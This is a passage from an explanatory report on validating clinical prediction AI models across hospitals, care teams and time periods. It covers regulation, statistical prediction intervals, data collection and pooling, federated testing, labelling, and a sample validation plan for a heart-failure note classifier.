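The two sides largely agree about a model that a hospital builds from its own data for its own use. Sperrin et al. and Collins et al. defend external validation but accept that such a model may not need it if the development data are large and representative and the internal testing is sound. Collins et al. call it "outdated and misinformed" for journals to reject every study without an external test. Futoma et al. concede that only data from several centres can show whether a model generalises to a new institution.

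Later papers treat the two kinds of test as complementary. Zvuloni and colleagues arrange them on a scale. The first level is external testing on several datasets. The second is for hospitals that have data but no labels, and uses the unlabelled records to adapt the model. The third is recurring local validation. The second level has the weakest support, since similar methods did no better than ordinary training on the Boston intensive-care records. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) recommends matching the test to the scope of use, with local and silent tests for a single institution and tests across institutions for wider use. *From bedside to bench* (2026) calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the setting where it was developed, but adds that no tool can ever be considered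 fully validated.

The remaining disagreement is about models that hospitals buy. The case for replacing external tests of these models is weak, because buyers need such tests to choose a product and the tests can reveal shortcuts that go unnoticed in local data. But there are strong reasons to add a local test. In Wong and colleagues' study of the Epic model, health systems needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases, and no external test could have given a hospital the right threshold for its own finetuned copy.

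Finetuning at every site also produces a large family of local versions, which Sperrin and colleagues warn is hard to maintain and track. Each version needs its own tests, and a result from one hospital is weaker evidence about the others once their models differ.

### What regulators require

The FDA regulates AI sold as a medical device in the United States. Its rules mainly concern manufacturers, and none of the FDA documents described here requires a hospital to test a model on its own patients.

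A manufacturer that wants to retrain a device already on the market may need to submit a new application, unless a predetermined change control plan covers the change. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan beforehand, together with the application for the device. In principle, a plan could cover finetuning at each hospital if it described how the company would test each version.

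The guidance doesn't require a manufacturer to have such a plan. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new submission even when a manufacturer has a plan.

The FDA has not yet settled how to measure the performance of AI devices after they are in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that companies evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave as clinical conditions change. It asked what measures and data sources people use, what should trigger a closer check, and what barriers they face. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request is not binding, as it is neither draft nor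 final guidance.

The FDA was still consulting in 2026. In August it issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which included monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). In October it listed AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In November ECRI, a nonprofit, said it would work with the FDA on tracking AI devices in hospitals. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method (Health Data Management, 2026, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*). It also urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

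RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, another former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. The framework would regulate these models without treating them as commercial devices.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative for its intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. The provider is responsible for meeting these requirements. This is usually the company that develops the system, but it can also be a hospital that builds a high-risk system and uses it under its own name. Article 10 is closer to targeted validation than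 to recurring local validation, since a provider could meet it with data from similar hospitals without testing the system at every site.

The rule does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Those products included medical devices when the Act was passed.

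Two sets of voluntary recommendations cover reporting. STANDING Together, which an international group published in December 2024, recommends that people who assemble health datasets document where the data came from, how they were collected, and which groups of patients are missing or poorly represented. It also recommends that developers choose suitable datasets and report how a model performs for different groups. TRIPOD+AI, published in the BMJ in April 2024, is a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. It covers the sources and dates of the data, the number and location of the centres, and any differences between the development and evaluation data.

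Neither document is legally binding, although a journal can make TRIPOD+AI a condition of publication. To judge how closely a study's patients, care and period match its own, a hospital needs the details these documents list. But both apply only when someone publishes a dataset or a study, and a hospital that tests a model only for its own use may never publish either.

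## How to collect finetuning and test data across sites, care teams and years

Most external tests of medical AI cover few hospitals. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems* reviews 572 studies of intensive-care models. Only 84 tested the model on outside data, and two American collections, MIMIC and eICU, accounted for 83.3% of those 84. Developers who want to know how a model will perform at other hospitals, with other care teams and in later years have to plan the dataset for that purpose.

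### Counting hospitals instead of patients

Patients at one hospital share its machines, referral routes, record system and staff. Testing a model on another 10,000 of them gives a more precise result for that hospital, but little information about how the model will perform at new hospitals, because the sample size for that question is the number of hospitals tested.

*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Debray and colleagues tested it in 12 studies with 10,014 patients, 1,897 of whom had a clot. On average the model predicted 102 clots for every 100 that occurred, with a 95% confidence interval of 79 to 132. If all the patients had come from one population, 1,897 clots would have been enough to estimate the ratio to within about 4%. The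 actual interval is much wider because the model's accuracy differed between studies and there were only 12 of them.

A prediction interval turns such differences into a forecast for one more hospital. The nine hospitals that tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model had a mean AUROC of 0.65, with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.069. The interval is:

mean ± t × SD × √(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of hospitals. The 1 under the root accounts for how far the new hospital may be from the mean, and 1/k for the uncertainty in the mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, and is larger when there are few hospitals, because the SD is then less certain. For nine hospitals t is 2.31, so the half-width is 2.31 × 0.069 × 1.054, or 0.17. The 95% prediction interval for the AUROC at a tenth hospital is therefore 0.49 to 0.82, which includes both chance (0.5)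 and most of the range Epic had reported. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is much narrower, 0.60 to 0.71, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model needs the range for a single hospital.

With the same SD, the half-width depends on the number of hospitals as follows.

| Hospitals tested | t | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 2.31 | 0.17 |
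| 12 | 2.20 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.14 |

Increasing the number of hospitals from three to nine cuts the width in half. Adding more hospitals after that narrows it only a little, because most of the remaining width comes from real variation between hospitals.

Testing more patients at each hospital hardly narrows the interval. Chance explains almost none of the variation in the nine results that Patel and colleagues list, so their SD would still be about 0.069 even with unlimited patients. The nine hospitals had about 68,000 encounters with sepsis, but if each had tested only 100 patients with sepsis and 1,000 without, the half-width would have risen only from 0.17 to 0.18.

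A team that treated all 807,000 encounters as one sample, regardless of hospital, would get a confidence interval of about ±0.002. Similar mistakes are common in medical research. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* reports on 31 Cochrane reviews that pooled studies as if the true effect were the same in each. In 26 of them, the studies may have differed moderately or greatly.

The formula assumes that AUROCs follow a normal distribution and that the new hospital is of the same kind as those tested. The nine tested hospitals belonged to one network, so the interval doesn't apply to a children's hospital or to another country. The formula also gives every hospital equal weight, which is reasonable here because chance contributes so little.

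That last assumption often fails. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (Snell, Ensor and colleagues, 2017) found in simulations that AUROCs were often skewed across studies. It recommends converting each AUROC to ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)) before the calculation and converting the results back afterward. For the nine hospitals, this gives a range of 0.48 to 0.80, almost the same as before. The conversion matters more when AUROCs are high. For the four health systems where Wong and colleagues tested version 2, the plain formula gives 0.71 to 1.04, although AUROC can't exceed 1. With the conversion, the range is 0.62 to 0.97.

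Snell and colleagues also use k − 2 degrees of freedom. With nine hospitals this makes little difference, but with three it raises t to 12.7 and makes the interval wider than the whole AUROC scale, so three hospitals are too few for a useful forecast.

### Leaving out a hospital and a period together

Leave-one-site-out testing gives one external result per hospital, which the team can use to calculate the prediction interval. For each left-out hospital, the team has to repeat every development step, including the choice of inputs and thresholds, without that hospital's data. The resulting models share most of their training data, so their results aren't fully independent and the interval is approximate.

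Such a test can easily leave out small hospitals. *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications* covers patients who had emergency abdominal surgery at 11 centres. The leave-one-out test was run only at the seven centres with at least 50 patients, to keep the estimates stable. This is statistically sensible, but the result describes larger centres.

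Data from a later period should be held out as strictly as data from a left-out hospital. In *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*, an earlier version of the EMDOT study, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022) found that the score from a random split was mostly higher than the score of any model developers could have had at the time. The team should therefore set aside the most recent period at every hospital and leave it unopened until the model and threshold are final. If they adjust the model after seeing the results and then test it again on the same period, that period has become tuning data.

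Combining the two tests can reveal a problem that neither finds alone. Suppose the AUROCs are as follows.

| | Same years as training | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Left-out hospital | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The later period alone lowers the score by 0.03, and the left-out hospital alone lowers it by 0.05. If these losses added up, the score with both changes would be 0.77. It is 0.72, so something probably changed at the left-out hospital that didn't change elsewhere, such as its record system. The external tests of Epic's version 1 supplied only the bottom right figure, so they couldn't separate the effect of site from the effect of time.

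Two models are enough to fill the table. The team trains one on data from all the hospitals and the other on data from all but one, then tests both on the same patients from the hospital left out of the second model's training.

### Quotas for care teams

A random sample of a hospital's notes contains few from small care teams, so whoever collects the data should set a quota for each care team. The quota should count only notes that contain the fact of interest, because some teams seldom record it. To get 50 notes with a seizure frequency from each group, the epilepsy researchers would have had to label about 140 notes written by specialists and 710 written by non-neurologists.

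The number of writers matters as well, for the same reason as the number of hospitals. If each clinician contributes m notes, the effective number of notes is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between a model's errors on two notes by the same clinician. With ρ = 0.05, 100 notes by four clinicians are worth about 45 independent notes, while 100 notes by 25 clinicians are worth 87.

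Each hospital should supply notes from every type of care team. If one hospital supplies all the specialists' notes and another all the emergency notes, nobody can tell whether a difference in performance comes from the team or the hospital. Cochrane makes the same point about subgroups of patients in its handbook for reviews of treatment trials, where it considers differences between subgroups more reliable when they are found within studies than between studies. It also advises choosing subgroups in advance, because searching through many of them usually produces a convincing but false explanation.

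Pooling data from different care teams can hide differences between them. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, platelet count and blood pressure were not significantly associated with sepsis across the whole hospital, but were in some individual services.

Quotas also distort the overall score, so the team has to weight each care team's result by its share of the notes in practice.

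Evaluators should still report the result for every combination of hospital, care team and period, with the number of cases and a confidence interval, and state the worst result prominently. A good average doesn't help emergency patients if the model does badly on emergency notes. But the worst of many results is partly due to chance. If 12 groups all have a true AUROC of 0.80 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03, the lowest measured AUROC will be about 0.75 on average. Evaluators should therefore retest the model on new cases from the worst group.

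### What to record with each case

Later users can explain a drop in performance only if the dataset records what might have caused it.

| Item | Example | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Site and department | Hospital 4, emergency | Differences in patients and referrals |
| Device and its software | Scanner model, type of troponin test | Changes in measurement |
| Author's role and a code for the author | Nurse practitioner, writer 112 | Differences between care teams and between writers |
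| Source of the text | Typed, template or AI scribe | Changes in documentation |
| Date of care | 14 March 2026 | Gradual and sudden temporal shift |
| Record-system version | Version number and date installed | Renamed or missing inputs |
| Label rule and labeller | Sepsis-3, two readers | Changes in the definition of the outcome |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 20 | Weights for the overall result |

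It is best to keep the data used to assign each label as well as the label itself. For sepsis, this includes the times of blood cultures, antibiotics and lactate tests. A team can then relabel the data when the definition changes. The sepsis definition is likely to change, since Dutta and colleagues note that an update to the Adult Sepsis Event definition is under consideration.

Privacy protection often removes these items. As Zhou and colleagues point out, data holders commonly delete timestamps before releasing medical records, which may be one reason few researchers test models over time. MIMIC-IV narrows dates only to three-year groups. The eICU collection identifies its hospitals only by number, so an outsider who finds that a model fails at hospital 73 can't ask what is different there. HiRID, a Swiss collection, identifies intensive-care stays but not patients, so researchers can't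 check whether the same person is in both the training and the test data.

A hospital can avoid some of this loss by replacing exact dates with less revealing labels, such as "first quarter of 2026, after the new record system" instead of "14 March 2026". Some combinations of labels would still identify people, for instance where a small hospital has only one neurologist. The hospital could then merge that group with another or keep the data in-house and run the test there.

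### When other hospitals' data help

The test set should include data from as many kinds of hospital as possible. Choosing data for the finetuning set is harder, because data from other hospitals can make the model perform worse.

In *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning* (2024), Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues used 334,812 intensive-care stays from four collections to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. When they applied a model trained on one collection to another, AUROC fell by as much as 0.200. They then trained models on three collections and tested them on the fourth. The AUROCs below come from the preprint, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023).

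| Outcome | Netherlands | Switzerland | 208 US hospitals (eICU) | Boston (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.819 | 0.791 | 0.827 | 0.833 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Sepsis | 0.742 | 0.746 | 0.711 | 0.787 |

The pooled models did roughly as well as the best model from a single outside collection. Pooling is useful because a developer seldom knows in advance which collection will suit a new hospital. But for kidney injury in Switzerland, the pooled model scored 0.683, while one trained on the Swiss data scored 0.826. The average over the four collections, 0.79, would not have shown this failure.

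The researchers also tried five training methods meant to make models work at new hospitals. None was consistently better than simply pooling the data. One raised the Swiss kidney score to 0.754 but lowered the score in the other three collections. The pooled models also often overestimated risk. Death rates ranged from 5.5% to 15.8% between collections, so a model trained on several of them can easily learn a base rate that is wrong for a new one. Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that models still needed compatible hospitals in their training data to perform well at a new hospital.

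Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, looked for a way to identify compatible hospitals before combining their data. They predicted death in intensive care at 12 eICU hospitals, using 1,500 training and 400 test patients from each. The effect of adding one hospital's data to another's ranged from a small loss in AUROC to a large gain. For example, adding data from hospital 443 raised AUROC by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

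The study measures compatibility with a simple classifier trained to tell the two hospitals' patients apart. The score is the average probability the classifier gives outside patients of being from outside. A score of about 0.5 means the hospitals look alike, and one close to 1 means they differ greatly. For hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals raised AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict which hospitals' data would transfer.

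The classifier is only a rough guide. Its correlation with the change in AUROC when a model moved between hospitals was −0.30, so it explained about 9% of the variation. At most of these hospitals, a test set of 400 patients contains only about 20 to 40 deaths, so differences of 0.015 could be due to chance, although Shen and colleagues averaged 25 training runs. At hospital 199, adding the three similar hospitals raised AUROC but lowered accuracy in the worst-served group of patients from 0.75 to 0.50. Shen and colleagues suspect this happened because the groups were small.

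The same outside data can help one hospital and not another. Suppose the true risk for one type of patient at a hospital is 20%, and the hospital can estimate it from its own patients alone or add 900 patients from elsewhere. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, including both chance error and bias from the outside patients.

| Local patients | Local data only | With 900 patients whose risk is 22% | With 900 patients whose risk is 25% |
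|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

With 100 local patients, chance is the main source of error, and adding similar outside patients nearly halves the error. With 1,000 local patients, adding similar outside patients doesn't help. Adding dissimilar patients makes the estimate worse in both cases. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* likewise found outside data useful only when local data were scarce or unavailable.

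### Adapting a shared model with few local labels

A hospital can also start from a model pretrained on another hospital's unlabelled records and use its own labels only for the final training step. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, using a public model pretrained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. They applied it to records from a children's hospital in Toronto, where the median age was seven, and to the Boston records in MIMIC-IV. For each of eight outcomes, they trained a logistic regression on the model's summary of each patient and compared it with gradient-boosted trees trained entirely on local data.

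| | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Local trees, all labels | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, all labels | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model after further pretraining on local records, all labels | 0.901 | 0.848 |

These are mean AUROCs. Only the further pretrained model's advantage over the local trees was statistically significant. With 128 labelled patients per outcome, up to 64 of whom had the outcome, that model matched the average AUROC of trees trained on all the labels. The further pretraining needs no labels, and with a tenth of Toronto's records or two fifths of Boston's, the model did about as well as a foundation model built locally from scratch.

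The figure of 128 understates how much data a hospital would need. The preprint *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (2023) reduced the training set but not the validation set used to tune the models. That set held 15% of the patients, or roughly 5,700 in Toronto and 6,600 in Boston. The study also split patients at random, so it shows that the model can move between hospitals but not how well it would perform in later years.

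Local trees still had the highest AUROC at both hospitals for one outcome, a stay of at least seven days. This was the most common outcome, with 6,115 cases in Toronto and 12,215 in Boston, so the local trees had the most cases to learn from.

### Pool, balance or stay local

Pooling data makes most sense for a hospital with few labelled cases, if similar hospitals can contribute. Such a hospital also has the fewest alternatives to pooling. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes a tool that three Dutch hospitals use, each with a model based on its own data. The paper notes that local training takes time and money, and that hospitals with little data may struggle with it.

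If the condition is much more common at some of the pooled hospitals than at others, the developer should also balance the finetuning set, so that the hospital doesn't reveal the answer. The chest X-ray studies show how readily models use that shortcut. Balancing by quota during collection is better than discarding cases afterwards, but the model then learns the wrong base rate. Guo and colleagues corrected for this with:

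corrected risk = p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − b) / b)

Here p is the risk predicted by a model trained on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, and b is the true rate of the outcome at the hospital. If b is 5%, a predicted risk of 60% becomes 7%.

Local data alone are better when they are plentiful, or when the outcome depends on how the hospital works. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. Models built from many institutions' data had done very well on other multi-institution data, but did much worse at a single new site. Models built at that site with the same method and inputs did very well. The paper suggests that the decision to move a child to intensive care depends on local beds, staff and protocols.

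These are starting points, and the hospital should compare the options on its own later data. At the small New York hospitals, adding similar notes from elsewhere worked better on a randomly chosen test set, but using only local notes worked better on a test set from a later period.

### Sending the code to the data

In federated testing, a coordinating team sends every hospital the same model and test program. Each hospital runs them on its own patients' records and returns only summary results. Because the records stay at the hospital, it is easier to include many hospitals, and each can use exact dates and author codes that it could never release.

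The hospitals can return counts instead of individual predictions. For each care team and period, they count the patients with and without the condition in each band of predicted risk, for example 0 to 5% and 5 to 10%. The coordinators can use these counts to calculate sensitivity, PPV and calibration, and to closely estimate AUROC. Very small counts may still identify someone, so hospitals usually have to merge or withhold them.

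The program can run at every site only if the records have the same format. Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *FoMoH*, prepared 14 prediction tasks at Columbia University in New York so that other hospitals could repeat them. They used a shared structure for the records and wrote each task's definition in a form that software can apply. They still couldn't test one model from Stanford, because the two hospitals' data represented units of measurement differently. At Columbia, 14.3% of laboratory tests had no numerical value and 5.3% had no unit.

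That mismatch at least stopped the test. A less obvious one can produce a plausible but wrong score, and the coordinators can't inspect the records to find the cause. In Toronto, the Stanford model generally processed about half as many coded events as a local foundation model, because its vocabulary lacked many of the hospital's codes. Each hospital should therefore also return the share of missing values and unknown codes, and the median of each input. It should also run the program on a few invented patients for whom the coordinators know the correct output.

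### Which cases to label

Labels for death or a long stay come from the records, but someone has to read notes and images to label them. The amount of reading depends mainly on how rare the condition is. If 2% of notes describe it, a team has to read about 3,200 random notes to find 64 that do. For finetuning, the team can read fewer notes by searching for likely cases with keywords or an existing model. This is risky for testing because the search misses unusual wording that the new model may also miss, so a test set should be a random sample within each quota.

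Existing labels can mislead for another reason, which is that many outcomes are known only for patients whom doctors decided to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, propose a way to correct for this and for a different mix of patients at a new hospital, using unlabelled records from there. Part of the method is to weight each labelled patient:

weight = (frequency of such patients at the new hospital / frequency at the old one) × (1 / chance that such a patient has a label)

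Suppose doctors at the old hospital test 80% of patients with chest pain and 20% of those without. Each tested patient without chest pain then represents five patients and gets a weight of 5, while each tested patient with chest pain gets a weight of 1.25. If patients without chest pain are twice as common at the new hospital, their weight doubles to 10.

In experiments on eICU data, the full method estimated a model's error more accurately than methods that corrected only one of the two problems. But it assumes that patients with the same recorded features have the same risk at both hospitals, and that the records contain everything that influenced the decision to test. A hospital can't check either assumption from the available data. The method could help a hospital decide which model to try, but the hospital would still need a modest number of new labels.

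### A plan for one imagined tool

Suppose a company finetunes a language model to read notes about patients with heart failure and estimate the probability that the illness has worsened since the last visit. Cardiologists, general physicians and emergency doctors write the notes, and about a quarter of the notes describe worsening.

The company recruits 12 hospitals from at least four networks. Half are small, and the 12 together use at least three record systems. Each hospital supplies the same number of notes from each of the three care teams.

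| Use | Period | Notes per care team at each hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 2023 and 2024 | 50 | 1,800 |
| Test, same years | 2023 and 2024 | 50 | 1,800 |
| Test, later period | January to June 2026 | 100 | 3,600 |

The notes are a random sample within each quota, with at most five from any one clinician where the hospital has enough staff. No patient is in both the finetuning and the test notes. A hospital that can't release its notes can still take part as a test site.

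The company finetunes one version of the model on all 1,800 notes, and 12 more versions that each leave out one hospital's notes. It tests every version on both periods to fill in the table of hospitals and periods described above. It also finetunes each of the 12 versions further on the 150 notes from the hospital it left out. This shows whether local finetuning is worth offering to customers.

If the AUROC is around 0.85, the later test measures it to within about 0.06 at each hospital. For one care team at one hospital, the margin is about 0.10, so only a severe failure will be noticeable. If the 12 hospitals' AUROCs have an SD of 0.05, the prediction interval for a thirteenth hospital is ±0.11. If the company had collected the same 3,600 notes from four hospitals, the interval would be about ±0.16, even though the company would have measured each hospital's AUROC more precisely.

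Labelling takes about 880 hours if each reader spends four minutes on a note. This assumes one reader for each finetuning note, two for each test note, and a third reader for the 10% of test notes on which the first two disagree. At $100 an hour, labelling costs about $88,000.

Before opening the later test, the company writes down what would count as failure, such as an AUROC below 0.75 for any care team across the 12 hospitals. It then labels 200 new notes from the second half of 2026 for the combination of hospital and care team with the worst result. If the result is still poor, the company collects more finetuning notes from that kind of team and doesn't offer the tool to such teams until a further test on unused notes shows it works for them.
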